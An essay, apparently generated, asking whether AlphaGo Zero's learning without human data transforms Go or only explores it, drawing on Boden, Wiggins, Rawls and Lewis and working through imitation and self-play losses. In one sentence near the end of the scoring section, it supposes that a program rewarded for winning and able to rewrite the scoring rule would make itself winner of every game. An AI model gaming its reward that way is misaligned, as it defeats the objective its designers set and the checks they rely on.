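# Learning without human data: does it let a machine transform a domain or only explore it?

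## The question and the terms it needs

AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero are computer programs built by DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, to play Go. In this board game, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid and try to surround the larger share of it. AlphaGo first learned to imitate human moves from records of thousands of games played by amateurs and professionals, then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero started with completely random moves, took only the stones on the board as input, and learned only from its own games (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017).

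Records of human play reflect human habits, including some that nobody has examined. A program trained without those records cannot inherit those habits, so it may be able to transform its domain, making possible what nobody working there could have conceived. Or it may only explore the domain, searching more widely and with fewer biases through a space that the rules of the game and the definition of winning fixed before training began.

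### Learning with and without human examples

Both programs rely on neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which training changes a little at a time. The training examples come from a probability distribution, called the training distribution, in which some situations are common, others rare and others absent. In AlphaGo's first phase, each example paired a position from a human game with the move the player chose, and training made that move slightly more probable in that position. This is supervised learning, or imitation. It trains the network to match the recorded moves, so the network receives the same kind of correction whether a move was brilliant or a blunder.

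Training here shapes a policy, the function that assigns a probability to each action in a situation, usually written π(a | s) for action a in situation s. Go programs of this family also learn a value, an estimate of how the game will end from a given position. AlphaGo had separate networks for policy and value, and AlphaGo Zero combined them into one.

In reinforcement learning, a program acts and eventually receives a reward, a number such as +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, without being told the correct move. Training then makes the actions that led to higher reward more probable. Kahn (2026) writes in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that the model learns by trial and error to maximise a reward "that the person training the model establishes". So a machine can learn without human examples and still pursue a goal that a human chose.

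In self-play, a program produces its own training examples by playing against copies of itself. In AlphaGo Zero, a network proposed moves and estimated who was ahead. A search algorithm used both to look further into the game and choose a move, usually a better one than the network had first proposed. The game continued to its end, and the rules determined the winner. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the side that had won. This made the next search stronger and the next games more useful for training, and the cycle repeated.

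Self-play differs mathematically from imitation in where the positions come from. Imitation raises the average of log π(a | s) over pairs of situation and move from a fixed human record. Self-play raises the expected reward over games that π itself generates, so every change in the policy also changes the positions it trains on. If the program starts to favour an odd move in the corner, it will soon see thousands of positions that follow from that move, even if no human record contains one. Silver and Hassabis write that the method is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". That is true of the game records, but people still wrote the rules, chose the reward and designed the search.

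### Boden's three types of creativity

Whether any of this could count as transforming Go depends on what transformation means. The usual terms come from the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. In *Three Types of Creativity*, the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy (2019) explains her theory with examples from art and mathematics.

Combinational creativity joins ideas that people had kept apart, as when a cook merges the cuisines of two distant countries. Exploratory creativity finds new and valuable things within an existing conceptual space, which is Boden's name for the set of ideas that a given style or set of rules can generate. Someone who writes a new limerick is exploring, because the joke is new but the five lines and the rhyme scheme stay the same. Transformational creativity changes the rules of the space so that previously impossible ideas become possible. The first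 poets to give up metre and rhyme did this when they wrote free verse, which the rules of the limerick don't allow.

Du Sautoy reports that Boden considers exploration to be 97 per cent of human creativity, and du Sautoy thinks computers excel at it. His example of exploration is the classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, which took mathematicians 150 years. Four axioms defined the whole space at the outset, yet it turned out to contain the Monster, a group that fits no pattern among the others.

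His example of transformation is the square root of minus one, which mathematicians introduced in the sixteenth century although many of them believed that no such number existed. He asks whether a computer would arrive at it if its data showed only that no number has a negative square. The computer faces two obstacles, a set of examples in which the number never appears and a definition of "number" that excludes it. A program without the examples but with the same definition would still have no legal way to write the answer.

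### What "escape" can mean

Writers often describe self-taught systems as escaping human knowledge or human limits. "Escaping" can refer to three separate achievements: training without human examples, behaving as no human has, and leaving the space that the system's rules and reward define.

The makers of a system can establish whether it trained without human examples by listing what went into it. Showing that its behaviour is novel requires comparing what it does with what people have done before. Boden distinguishes psychological creativity, where an idea is new to whoever has it, from historical creativity, where it is new to everyone. A program that teaches itself from nothing may make many discoveries that are new to it but that people made centuries ago. To show that a system has left its space, one needs a valuable output that the original rules would have forbidden or that the original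 reward could not have counted as a success.

None of these achievements guarantees another. A program that learns noughts and crosses from random play uses no human examples, yet it ends up playing the same drawn games that schoolchildren know. Two players who place Go stones at random will soon reach a position that has almost certainly never occurred before, but its novelty is worthless. Programs that learn from human examples can also produce something new. Silver and Hassabis credit AlphaGo with "novel techniques" in its games against the champions Lee Sedol and Ke Jie, and those versions had started from human games. All of these programs, however they trained, made legal moves and tried to win.

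Yet people often treat evidence for one achievement as evidence for another. In their post, Silver and Hassabis move from the absence of human games to the program's unconventional strategies, and then to hopes for protein folding and new materials. They qualify the last step with an "if" and limit it to "structured problems", but readers tend to overlook these qualifications. New moves on a fixed board are good evidence that a learner doesn't need human examples on that board, but much weaker evidence about a science whose rules nobody has fully written down.

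### The case for experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, make a bold claim for learning without human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict agents with superhuman abilities that learn mostly from their own experience. They argue against relying on large language models, which are networks that learn to predict human text and that developers then refine with human examples and preferences.

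Silver and Sutton grant that imitating people reproduces many human abilities to a competent level, but they doubt that imitation alone can go far beyond that level. Developers have already used most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system, or soon will have. Existing records also don't contain new theorems, technologies or scientific breakthroughs, because these lie outside what people now understand. Further progress therefore needs data that improve as the learner improves, and Silver and Sutton think such data can come from the learner interacting with its environment.

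Silver and Sutton argue that human judgement also limits what a model can learn. Developers often reward a language model when a human rater approves of its answer. The rater judges the answer before anyone has acted on it, so training does not reinforce strategies that raters undervalue. Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, which come from the environment itself, such as exam results for a tutoring system, resting heart rate and sleep for a health assistant, or tensile strength for a program that looks for new materials. A person can also supply a grounded reward, for example by reporting how a cake tasted instead of judging the recipe.

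Silver and Sutton extend the worry to whole ways of thinking. They suggest that a system that had learned to reason from human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event through spirits, and one from 300 years ago through Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond both by making hypotheses and running experiments. A machine with no such contact with the world would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". This is the closest they come to discussing transformational creativity, because the physicists who followed Newton changed the terms in which people could state a problem.

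Their evidence is more modest. They cite AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also taught itself chess, for "fundamentally new strategies" in chess and Go, but these were new ways of playing under fixed rules. They also cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language for another program to check. AlphaProof started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more, all under the checker's fixed standard for what counts as a proof.

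Silver and Sutton also need more support for one step in their argument. The fact that no record contains a breakthrough does not mean that a learner trained on records cannot reach it. According to du Sautoy, Grigori Perelman settled the Poincaré conjecture by applying tools for understanding flow over surfaces to a problem about possible shapes. Much of the material was already on record, but the combination was new.

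Silver and Sutton are more careful in the paper than in its title. They remark in a footnote that experience and human data "are not exact opposites", since a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part of that experience. They concede that the self-play systems never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to the open-ended problems of the real world. To make that move, they propose a reward that can itself change. A neural network would combine signals from the environment according to a user's goal, and the user's feedback would correct the combination over time. The space that the reward defines would then change, but through a person's continuing adjustments.

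Both men have since founded companies to pursue the idea. Silver's is Ineffable Intelligence, in London. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes his aim of building an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Kahn reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion and had taken on six "cofounders" by September. Between those months, it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). News coverage up to early October 2026 seems to include no experimental results from the company, so its work does not yet provide evidence for the argument.

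In July, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Nichols, 2026) reported the launch of Sutton's company, Oak Lab. A month earlier, Sutton had argued that generative AI imitates well but cannot evaluate its own outputs, and so cannot make real discoveries. He wants agents that handle variation, evaluation and selection on their own, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*.

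He and his co-founder, Khurram Javed, also object to synthetic data, meaning training examples that a program generates. They call it "a big mistake" in a podcast episode, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The objection fits what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator, so a learner's picture of it is always an approximation and has to keep changing. Silver and Sutton had argued more narrowly in 2025 that any static procedure for generating data will soon fall behind the learner it serves. Self-play answers that narrower objection because the opponent improves along with the learner, but it answers the broader one only in games and similar closed systems. The rules of Go define the game completely, so a simulator of it leaves nothing out, whereas a simulated cell or economy leaves out a great deal,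 and a learner confined to it cannot discover what the programmers omitted. If Sutton and Javed are right, AlphaGo Zero is a poor guide to what learning in a simulator can do outside such closed systems.

### The case for starting from human text

Sutton has used a video of an infant crawling about and examining his toys to show what language models lack; NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) describes one such talk. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, draws a different lesson from infants. After Sutton made his case on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Karpathy replied on 1 October 2025 in an essay called *Animals vs Ghosts*. He granted that the criticism of finite and biased human data has weight, according to *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts*, an online account of his career. But a newborn's brain already has structure that evolution has shaped. TBPN Digest's *Andrej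 Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025) summarizes his reply as arguing that random interaction alone could not produce such inborn knowledge.

Developers cannot rerun evolution, so they take a different route, which Karpathy described on Patel's podcast later that month as "training by imitation of humans" (quoted on Simon Willison's weblog). He calls the products "ghosts" that mimic people, and he would like developers to make them more animal-like over time. On this view, human text plays roughly the same role for a machine as evolution does for an infant.

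An example from the same conversation shows how the start helps. To teach a language model to operate a computer, developers have it write commands such as click(x=3, y=2), which software then carries out. According to *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (ishankhire, 2026), the model first learns to predict what people did in recorded demonstrations, then goes through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The model can make progress at this second stage because it already has some representation of what the things on the screen mean.

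Without human examples to start from, the learner may never find a reward. Two Go programs that move at random can still finish a game, and one of them wins, so the learner gets some feedback from each game. But a network that emits random characters will practically never write a correct proof of a hard theorem, so its attempts all score zero and it has no successes to learn from. AlphaGo Zero therefore shows that human examples aren't always necessary, but it is weak evidence that an agent could do without them in mathematics or in using a computer.

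Karpathy holds that animals use reinforcement learning only for things like motor skills, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, thinks that people also use it for intellectual tasks. Patel takes a middle position in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), treating imitation as continuous with reinforcement learning and complementary to it. He borrows a comparison from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who likened the human text used for training to fossil fuel because it is non-renewable. StationLM's *Dwarkesh Podcast* quotes Patel's reply that burning fossil fuels did not put civilisation on a dead-end track.

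Silver and Sutton disagree with Karpathy less than the metaphors of ghosts and fuel suggest. Silver and Sutton count AlphaProof as a success for learning from experience, although it began with human proofs, and Karpathy does not want machines to stop at imitation. The harder question is whether starting from human data sets a lasting limit on what later training can find.

Nautilus' *Can "Beginner's Mind" Help AI with Creativity?* describes a recent experiment at the startup Lila Sciences that bears indirectly on the question. To deprive language models of knowledge about a single topic, the researchers trained one model on unrelated material until it had lost most of what it knew about the topic, and built smaller ones from text without it. When asked for new ways to clean teeth, these models came up with more original ideas than an ordinary model or one told to feign ignorance. One idea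 was a "tongue stone" that the user pushes around the mouth with the tongue. Another model, acting as a mentor, then made the ideas more practical. The ignorant models failed on a harder topic, the design of neural networks by simulated evolution. The experiment doesn't test a learner that starts from nothing, because the models lacked only a small part of their human data and everything else they knew still came from people.

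## Conceptual analysis: the rules of a game and the conventions of playing it

Transformational creativity changes the rules of a space, so whether a program transformed Go depends on what counts as a rule of Go. Players use the word "rule" both for the ban on putting a stone on an occupied point and for advice that teachers give beginners, such as not to crawl along the second line from the edge. Someone who breaks the ban has stopped playing Go, but a player can ignore the advice and still win.

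### Rules that make the game

The American philosopher John Rawls gave a classic account of this difference in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955). Some rules summarise which decision has tended to turn out best in many similar cases. Because the cases came before the rule, anyone may ask whether it suits the case at hand. Other rules define a practice and come before any case of it. In Rawls's example, people could throw a ball and swing a piece of wood without baseball, but nobody could steal a base, because that act exists only under the rules. If a batter argued that it would be best on the whole for him to have a fourth strike this time, people would take it as a joke.

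John Searle, in *Speech Acts* (1969), called rules that define a practice constitutive. He contrasted them with regulative rules, such as table manners, which govern something people would do anyway. Constitutive rules often have the form "X counts as Y in context C". In Go, a group of stones with no empty point next to it counts as captured, and two passes in a row count as the end of the game. The rules also forbid certain repetitions of earlier positions and give White extra points, called komi, to compensate for moving second. The player with the higher score wins.

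Strategic conventions are summaries in Rawls's sense. They condense the experience of many games into advice, and a player who ignores the advice breaks no rule. In *Insightful artificial intelligence*, the philosopher of science Marta Halina (2021) cites the proverb "the second line is the route to defeat" and another that recommends the fourth line for influence and the third for territory. Joseki, the standard corner sequences that players regard as fair to both sides, are also conventions of this kind.

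Programmers can make advice work like a constitutive rule by preventing a program from making the moves it warns against. In Go, an eye is an empty point surrounded by a player's own stones, and a group with two eyes is safe from capture. Filling one's own eye is legal but nearly always a blunder, so programmers used to exclude such moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that all previous programs used this heuristic, whereas AlphaGo Zero could choose any legal move. Removing this piece of human knowledge gave the program more moves to choose from, all of which the rules of Go already allowed.

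### Advice and agreement

The philosopher David Lewis worked out a stricter meaning of "convention" in *Convention* (1969). It applies to situations where people need to match each other's behaviour and could do so in more than one way. Driving on the left is an example. Drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, each prefers to keep left as long as the rest do, and keeping right would have served equally well. Nobody could discover that the British have been wrong to drive on the left, because the expectation that others will do so makes it right.

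Joseki are different because one player's gain in Go is the other's loss, and a player should be pleased when the opponent leaves a joseki for a weaker move. The proverb about the second line is a claim about what wins games. Agreement among professionals is evidence for it, but it could be false even if they all believed it. Halina reports that people have played Go for over 3,000 years and that professionals before AlphaGo thought they were converging on perfect play.

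Self-play can therefore test strategic conventions, since a game has a winner whatever experts think of the moves, but it cannot test conventions of Lewis's kind. Two copies of a program that learned to drive on empty roads might settle on the left or the right. Neither choice would be a discovery about driving, and either would be dangerous in a country that drives on the other side. Learning without human data keeps a Go program from inheriting mistaken advice, but it deprives a program learning driving or English of its main evidence of what people do.

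Go also depends on some conventions in Lewis's sense. Players in different countries use Chinese, Japanese or Korean scoring, and which one they use matters less than both players using the same one. A scoring rule can therefore be constitutive of the game even though the players adopt it by convention.

### Separating the space from the search

Boden does not specify exactly which rules define a conceptual space. In *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (2006), the computer scientist Geraint Wiggins argues that she does not clearly separate the rules that decide what belongs in the space from the rules by which someone finds things in it. He begins with a universe U of everything conceivable, including partial and abstract ideas, then introduces three sets of rules.

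R decides which members of U belong to the conceptual space C:

C = {c in U : R accepts c}

T is a particular creator's technique. It starts from an empty concept and repeatedly produces new ideas from old ones, and it may use the other two sets to do so. E evaluates the results. Wiggins illustrates the difference between R and T with an expert organist and a beginner who both harmonise a melody in the style of Bach. The rules of the style are the same for both, but the organist has far better technique.

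Once R and T are separate, a creator can reach something new in several ways. Exploration can use a good technique to find an item in C that everyone else had missed. T-transformation, as Wiggins calls it, changes the technique to reach a part of C that the old one could not. R-transformation changes R, and is closest to what Boden meant by transformation. Wiggins's example is August Kekulé's proposal that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring, at a time when chemists allowed only chains. Kekulé changed which structures were allowed, but chemists still judged a structure by how well it explained the chemical data.

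A technique can also produce items outside C, which Wiggins calls aberration. The aberration is perfect if all of these items have value, productive if only some do, and pointless if none do. When one of them turns out to be good, the community may widen R to include it.

Wiggins doubts that transformation always deserves more credit than exploration. Changing the rules R might add only one unimportant item to the space, while exploration might discover something extremely hard to find. He also treats transformation as a search through possible rules, so the creator must in some sense be aware of the rules it is using. If the creator departs from them by accident, he calls the result serendipitous.

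### AlphaGo Zero when R is the legal rules

In Go, each item in U can be a sequence of moves, finished or unfinished, legal or not, with the empty board as the empty concept. R contains the rules of legal play, so C contains every legal game. T is AlphaGo Zero's neural network together with its search, and E is winning. The designers gave the program the legal moves in every position, so it could not produce anything outside C, and on this reading it explored Go without transforming it.

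AlphaGo Zero also changed its technique. Silver and colleagues report that each new version of the network played 400 games against the best version so far, and replaced it as the source of training games only if it won more than 55 per cent. This procedure searches among techniques using a fixed standard of success, so it fits Wiggins's T-transformation well. However, Wiggins would still require awareness of the rules, and it is hard to see how an automatic procedure for adjusting numbers meets that requirement.

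It is less clear whether the new technique made anything newly reachable. A player who picks legal moves at random can in principle produce any legal game, including a perfect one, but the chance is negligible. Halina gives about 250 possible moves for a typical position, so a random player would produce one particular sequence of thirty moves about once in 10⁷² attempts. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three-day training run. Training made good games, which were already possible, likely enough to occur.

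Whether a large change in probability counts as a change of space depends on how we define the space. In *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes*, Lahikainen, Ady and Guckelsberger (2024) translate Wiggins's framework into the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning, where each action moves the agent from one state to another. They list eleven possible translations and work out three. If the items in the space are states, the space is the set of all states, which the agent cannot change. If the items are whole sequences of states and actions, the space can instead contain only the sequences whose probability exceeds some threshold α. A new policy that raises a valuable sequence's probability above α then transforms the space.

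Under that second definition, AlphaGo Zero transformed its own space many times. A noughts and crosses program also transforms its space when it learns to take the centre square. Lahikainen and colleagues defend the definition by arguing that a policy resembles what Boden calls a style of thinking. They have a point, but the definition makes transformation a routine part of learning, so it can't distinguish a program that remakes a domain from one that is getting better at it.

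*Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021), a paper about a program that generates new artefacts, goes further and treats the distinction as a matter of degree. It says that hard constraints limit some searches and biases in the search process limit others. This describes strategic conventions well. A player who believes the proverb about the second line is biased against the moves it discourages, and a strong enough bias has nearly the same effect as a prohibition. The legal rules are different. More training can overcome a bias, but AlphaGo Zero's search never lists illegal moves, so no amount of training will give one a probability above zero.

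### AlphaGo Zero when R is accepted good play

Suppose instead that R contains what strong players accept as good Go. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero found several professional joseki during training and eventually preferred previously unknown variants. Its play therefore fell partly inside this smaller space and partly outside it. The play outside it included both winning ideas and the blunders of early training, so Wiggins would call it productive aberration.

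However, the program had never held this R. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that they built in: the rules, a way of scoring, the shape of the board, and the fact that rotating the board or swapping the colours makes no difference apart from komi. Nothing on the list concerns what experts approve of. Someone who has never heard of a sonnet and writes a fifteen-line poem has not rebelled against the sonnet. Kekulé, by contrast, gave up an assumption that he had shared with the chemists around him.

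*Universe of Thoughts* (2025), a proposal for language models, makes the same requirement explicit. It divides the rules of a problem into immutable requirements, H, and rules or assumptions that may change, R. Ordinary search looks for a solution under both. Transformational search first changes R to R′, then looks for a solution under H and R′, and keeps R′ only if the original task and its main difficulty remain. In Go, H would be the legal rules and R the strategic conventions. On this definition, breaking with convention can be transformational even though the game stays the same, which seems right. But AlphaGo Zero had only H and no R to alter, so its search was ordinary.

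The earlier AlphaGo has a better claim to transformation. Halina reports that its policy network learned from 160,000 games by strong human players until it could predict 56 per cent of expert moves. The network thus held a rough statistical picture of accepted play. The search then gave some weight to moves it had rarely tried, so AlphaGo could choose a move that the network rated unlikely. When it did, it departed from a habit it had learned. In Wiggins's terms the habit belonged to T, since it guided the search and did not define what counted as Go, and nothing suggests that the program was aware of it. Still, if transformation means overturning a convention one has absorbed, training without human data makes it harder to achieve, because the learner absorbs no human convention to overturn.

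Accepted good play may also be unsuitable as R, because Wiggins uses R for what something is and E for how good it is, and "good Go" mixes the two. Boden mixes them too when she defines a conceptual space as a way of thinking that some social group both knows and values, an inconsistency that Lahikainen and colleagues point out. Letting R contain what players find normal, whatever its quality, repairs the reading. AlphaGo Zero's play still falls outside R, and the players must still decide whether to widen their idea of normal Go. Wiggins requires a group to agree before changing any R it shares, and a program that only plays games does not take part in that agreement.

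### Four views of AlphaGo

Much of the disagreement about AlphaGo arises because writers have different spaces in mind. The view that its play was exploratory draws on du Sautoy's claim that computers excel at exploration, though *Three Types of Creativity* does not assign AlphaGo to one of Boden's types. If the rules of the game define the space, this view is correct, because every move was legal.

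Du Sautoy's own examples make this argument less decisive. He lists the idea that eyes go on either side of the nose among the assumptions that transformational artists dropped. That idea was a convention of painting, and a Picasso portrait that ignores it is still a portrait. If cubism transformed painting without breaking any rule that makes something a painting, then the fact that AlphaGo followed the rules of Go does not by itself show that it failed to transform the game. Someone who thinks AlphaGo only explored Go could reply that cubism also changed what people looked for in a picture, while the aim in Go stayed the same. Kekulé's ring weakens that reply, because chemists judged it by the standard they already had.

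Halina reaches a more generous verdict, although she first denies AlphaGo another kind of creativity. She compares it with animals that solve unfamiliar problems, such as ravens that work out how to pull up food on a string. Psychologists look at whether such animals can try out actions in their heads and whether they understand objects in a way that carries over to new situations. Halina thinks AlphaGo's search is a fair equivalent of trying out actions in the head. But the program lacks the general understanding, because everything it knows concerns one version of Go.

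She nevertheless finds "a compelling case" that AlphaGo is responsible for transformational creativity. She relies on Boden's definition of a conceptual space as something "familiar to (and valued by) a certain social group". On this definition, the conceptual space of Go belongs to its players, and she argues that AlphaGo changed how they think about the game. She cites its tendency to leave joseki unfinished, its moves against the proverbs, and Lee Sedol's remark that moves people had thought creative turned out to be conventional.

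Halina also suggests that people had missed these moves because of functional fixedness, the tendency to see an object only in its usual role. In a well-known test, people have to attach a candle to a wall using a box of tacks, and few think of emptying the box and using it as a shelf. Proverbs and joseki help Go players learn and remember, but they may narrow their attention in the same way. This explanation is plausible, though Halina notes that research on the psychology of Go is limited, and most of her evidence is commentary by professionals. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee had also learned from human games, so if Halina is right, a program can escape this fixation without giving up human data.

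The weak step in Halina's argument is the word "responsible". A fossil can overturn what palaeontologists believe, but nobody calls the fossil creative. AlphaGo did much more than a fossil, because it searched for good moves and evaluated them, and it deserves credit for finding them. People's understanding of Go changed afterwards, when players studied the games and revised their advice. Halina shows that AlphaGo caused a transformation of the players' space, but not that the program carried it out.

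The philosopher Lorenzo Magnani reaches nearly the opposite conclusion because he starts from the game. In *AlphaGo, Locked Strategies, and Eco-Cognitive Openness*, he compares three settings in which people form hypotheses. Scientific discovery is the most open, since entirely new kinds of evidence can turn up and ideas can come from any discipline. In medical diagnosis, the list of possible diseases is given in advance, but new symptoms, instruments and research keep arriving. In Go, only the strategies can improve. No stones of another colour appear during play, and the board never becomes hexagonal. Magnani calls such strategies "locked" and ranks the creativity they permit below even the creativity of medical diagnosis.

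Magnani's argument applies to people as much as to machines. He accepts this in *Abductive Intelligence, Creativity, Generative AI* (2025), where he writes that both human and AI strategies in Go rely on fixed rules and data. The lock is therefore no reason to rank AlphaGo below Lee Sedol as a Go player. Lee, unlike AlphaGo, can invent a different game. Magnani remarks in a note elsewhere that people can always propose new rules and boards, and he thinks this leaves his argument intact. He is right about playing Go, but the human advantage then lies outside the game, in an activity that no Go program has been given the chance to attempt.

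Magnani also fails to distinguish between the limits set by a program's training data and those set by the rules of the game. AlphaGo Zero shows that they are separate, because it learned without human games but still had to follow the same rules. Creativity under fixed rules also need not be modest, as the classification of the finite simple groups shows.

Boden seems to have published no verdict on AlphaGo, and her general position allows either answer. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), she holds that AI can model all three forms of creativity, so she has no objection in principle to a transformational machine. *Creativity and AI*, a reply to her later work, also attributes to her the view that "real" creativity involves autonomy, intentionality, valuation, emotion and consciousness. If that is her view, she could grant that a program's moves transformed a space and still deny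 that the program was really creative.

The space could also be an individual's own understanding of a problem, which is how *Creativity of Deep Learning* (2020) interprets Boden. For AlphaGo Zero, this would be whatever its network represents about Go. That certainly changed during training, from nothing useful to an understanding of territory and capture. But a child who learns the game goes through a similar change, and one wouldn't say that the child had transformed Go.

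### A constitutive rule that did change

AlphaGo Zero's designers changed the constitutive rules of Go for its training. Under the scoring that people normally use, a game ends when both players pass, usually once the borders between their territories are settled. The players then agree on which stones still on the board are dead, meaning they could not avoid capture, and remove them before counting. This works because both players can see what would happen if they continued.

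A program that starts from random play has no such understanding. Both sides may pass while half the board is undecided. The designers also stopped every game after 722 moves, twice the number of points on the board, a limit that ordinary Go doesn't have. Silver and colleagues explain that Chinese, Japanese and Korean scores are not well defined when a game stops before the borders are resolved. Without a score, there is no winner to determine the reward the program learns from.

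For self-play and for the simulated games inside the search, they therefore used Tromp-Taylor scoring, which counts every stone on the board as alive. Players score one point for each of their stones and one for each empty point that connects, along empty points, only to their own colour. An empty point that connects to both colours counts for neither. A computer can apply this to any position without the players having to agree on anything.

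The choice of scoring can decide a game. Suppose Black has enclosed ten points, one holding a dead white stone and the other nine empty and connected. Under Chinese scoring, the players remove the dead stone and Black receives all ten points. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, White receives one point for the stone, and the nine empty points count for neither player because they touch both colours. The margin shifts by eleven points, which is more than the 7.5 points of komi in the version of Go that AlphaGo learned. Black can avoid the loss by capturing the stone before passing, and if both players capture all dead stones first, the two methods normally agree. AlphaGo Zero trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring, but its designers went back to Chinese scoring for all tournament and evaluation games, so it was tested under a different definition of winning.

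Taking people out of the training required a change of rules, because the usual ones relied on human players to recognise a finished game. AlphaGo Zero could not have made this change itself, since its only actions were to place a stone, pass or resign. The power to edit the rules would not have been enough. Wiggins holds that E must be independent of R for transformation to occur. Chemists could compare rings with chains because the chemical data did not depend on either. Winning at Go is likewise independent of strategic conventions, so self-play can show that a proverb is bad advice. But winning is defined by the scoring rule, so a program that was rewarded for winning and could rewrite that rule would do best to make itself the winner of every game. The designers judged Tromp-Taylor scoring by whether it gave a definite result in every position, a standard that was not part of AlphaGo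 Zero's reward.

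## Theory: what each way of learning can reach

The way a machine learns Go determines which of the games allowed by the rules it is likely to find. Fairly simple mathematics describes where imitation, self-play and the reinforcement learning used for language models would each end up with unlimited data and a perfect network. Real training falls well short of those conditions, so the mathematics gives limits and tendencies rather than predictions.

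### Imitation and its ceiling

Imitation minimises the cross-entropy between the human record and the policy. Write h(a | s) for the share of human players who choose move a in position s. The cross-entropy in that position is

H(h, π) = −Σₐ h(a | s) log π(a | s),

and it splits into two parts:

H(h, π) = H(h) + KL(h ‖ π).

H(h), the entropy of the human choices, measures how much the players vary among themselves, and training cannot change it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so the policy with the lowest possible loss copies the human frequencies exactly.

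Suppose 70 per cent of players choose move A, 30 per cent choose move B, and A loses the game. A policy that copies these frequencies has a training loss of 0.61. A better policy that gives B a probability of 90 per cent has a training loss of 1.64, and training would push it back towards the losing move. Positions that people never reach add nothing to the training loss, so what the network does there depends on how it generalises.

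Silver and colleagues warn that expert data may impose a ceiling on a system trained this way, but the system can still become stronger than its best teacher. Suppose many players each find the best move in 60 per cent of positions but have different weaknesses. In any one position, about 60 per cent of them choose the best move and the others scatter over four worse ones. A program that learns this distribution and samples its moves from it will also be right 60 per cent of the time. If it always plays the most probable move instead, it will be right every time and beat all of its teachers. Researchers have tested this possibility with chess models.

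Imitation can filter out the individual mistakes of the players a program learns from, but it reinforces the mistakes that most of them share, such as a bad strategic convention. If 70 per cent of players follow a bad proverb, a program that always plays the most probable move will follow it in every game, which is worse than the average player.

### A program that imitates its own search

AlphaGo Zero also learns by imitation, but it imitates the results of its own search. Its network takes a position s and returns a policy p and a value v, written (p, v) = f_θ(s), where θ is the network's adjustable parameters. The policy p gives the probability of each move, and v ranges from −1 if the player about to move is expected to lose to +1 if that player is expected to win. Training starts with random θ, so neither output is useful at first.

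Before each move the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations through 1,600 simulations. For every move in the tree it stores the number of visits N, the average result Q and the probability P that the network gave the move. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + k · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)),

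where k is a constant. Q favours moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula favours moves that the network recommends and the search has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program uses that value to update the averages along the whole path. If the game is over at that point, the rules supply the result.

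The program then turns the visit counts into search probabilities, with πₐ proportional to N(s, a)^(1/τ). (Silver and colleagues use π for these search probabilities and p for the network's own policy.) For the first 30 moves of a training game, τ is 1, so a move with three times the visits is three times as likely to be played. After that, τ is close to zero and the program plays the most visited move.

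When the game ends, the rules determine z, which is +1 if the player to move in a given position went on to win and −1 if that player lost. The program stores each position with its π and z, and training adjusts θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong forecasts. If the network had put v at 0.2 and the player lost, the term is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44. The middle term is the cross-entropy used in imitation, with the search's move probabilities replacing the human moves as the target. Suppose the network had given move A 20 per cent and move B 80 per cent, and the search spent 1,200 visits on A and 400 on B. The search probabilities are then 75 and 25 per cent, and the term is 1.26. It would fall to its minimum of 0.56 if the network's probabilities matched the search's. The last term is 0.0001 times the sum of the squares of all the adjustable values, and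 it discourages the network from memorising its training games.

Silver and colleagues also trained a second network on human games, using the same loss but with less weight on the forecast. For that network they set π to 1 for the move the person had played and to 0 for all others. The two ways of learning therefore differ mostly in the source of the target. Unlike a human record, which is fixed, the search improves whenever the network does.

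Silver and colleagues describe the loop as a form of policy iteration, an older method that alternates between estimating how well a policy does and improving it. In AlphaGo Zero, search improves the policy, and the outcomes of games played with search provide the estimate. Early in training, the only reliable information comes from finished games. A network can learn from these to judge positions near the end. The search can then use those judgements to choose better moves slightly earlier, so knowledge spreads backwards from the final score towards the opening.

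### Which games self-play can reach

A network with random values gives every legal move some probability, and the search excludes none of them. In training games, the program also replaces a quarter of the network's recommendation for the current position with random noise, so the search may still try a move that the network has learned to give a low probability. With unlimited simulations, the search would eventually visit every move, because the second part of the formula keeps growing for any move the search passes over while it visits others.

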